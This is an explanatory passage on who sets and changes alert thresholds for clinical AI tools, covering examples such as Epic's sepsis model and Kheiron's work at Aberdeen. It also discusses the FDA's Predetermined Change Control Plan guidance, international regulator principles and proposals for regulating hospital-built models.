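The vendor knows how its model behaves, but the hospital has the patients' outcomes and knows how many alerts its staff can answer. Epic let hospitals choose their own sepsis threshold, whereas Kheiron supplied the thresholds for Aberdeen. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that scanner upgrades are often outside the AI maker's control. A vendor responsible for the threshold therefore depends on the hospital to report these upgrades.

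Regulators have a say as well, because a different threshold can change how safe a medical product is. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices ask for approval of future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance, issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three things:

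- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

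The FDA adds in a presentation that a plan should state whether the manufacturer will make each change manually or automatically, and whether it will apply everywhere or only locally. In principle, local changes could allow different thresholds at different hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that the device's label should tell users about the plan, because they may have to install updates and the device's performance may change.

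A manufacturer could plan in advance for a problem like the one in Aberdeen. In a hypothetical plan, it might propose to collect 500 cases after every scanner upgrade, set a threshold that restores the previous recall rate, and test that threshold on labeled images before use. The plan could also set a minimum sensitivity, below which the hospital would stop using the tool on that machine. The Aberdeen team did not recalibrate before its live study in 2023, partly because it lacked approvals.

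Automatic alignment is harder to approve, because the software would alter its own output without anyone checking labels. Roschewitz and colleagues accept that a manufacturer would have to agree on the procedure with regulators and provide human oversight. They see alignment as a way to correct scores between regular audits, which would continue.

Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA is still developing its own approach, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the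 agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

Models that a hospital builds for its own use fit less easily into a regulatory system designed for commercial products. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* quotes three experts who support the idea. Gottlieb opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

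A plan for changing a threshold should also cover changing it back. Meta's "temporary" removal thresholds of October 2023 were still in force two months later. If Meta had published an end date or a condition for restoring the old values, the Oversight Board could have checked whether the company kept to it.
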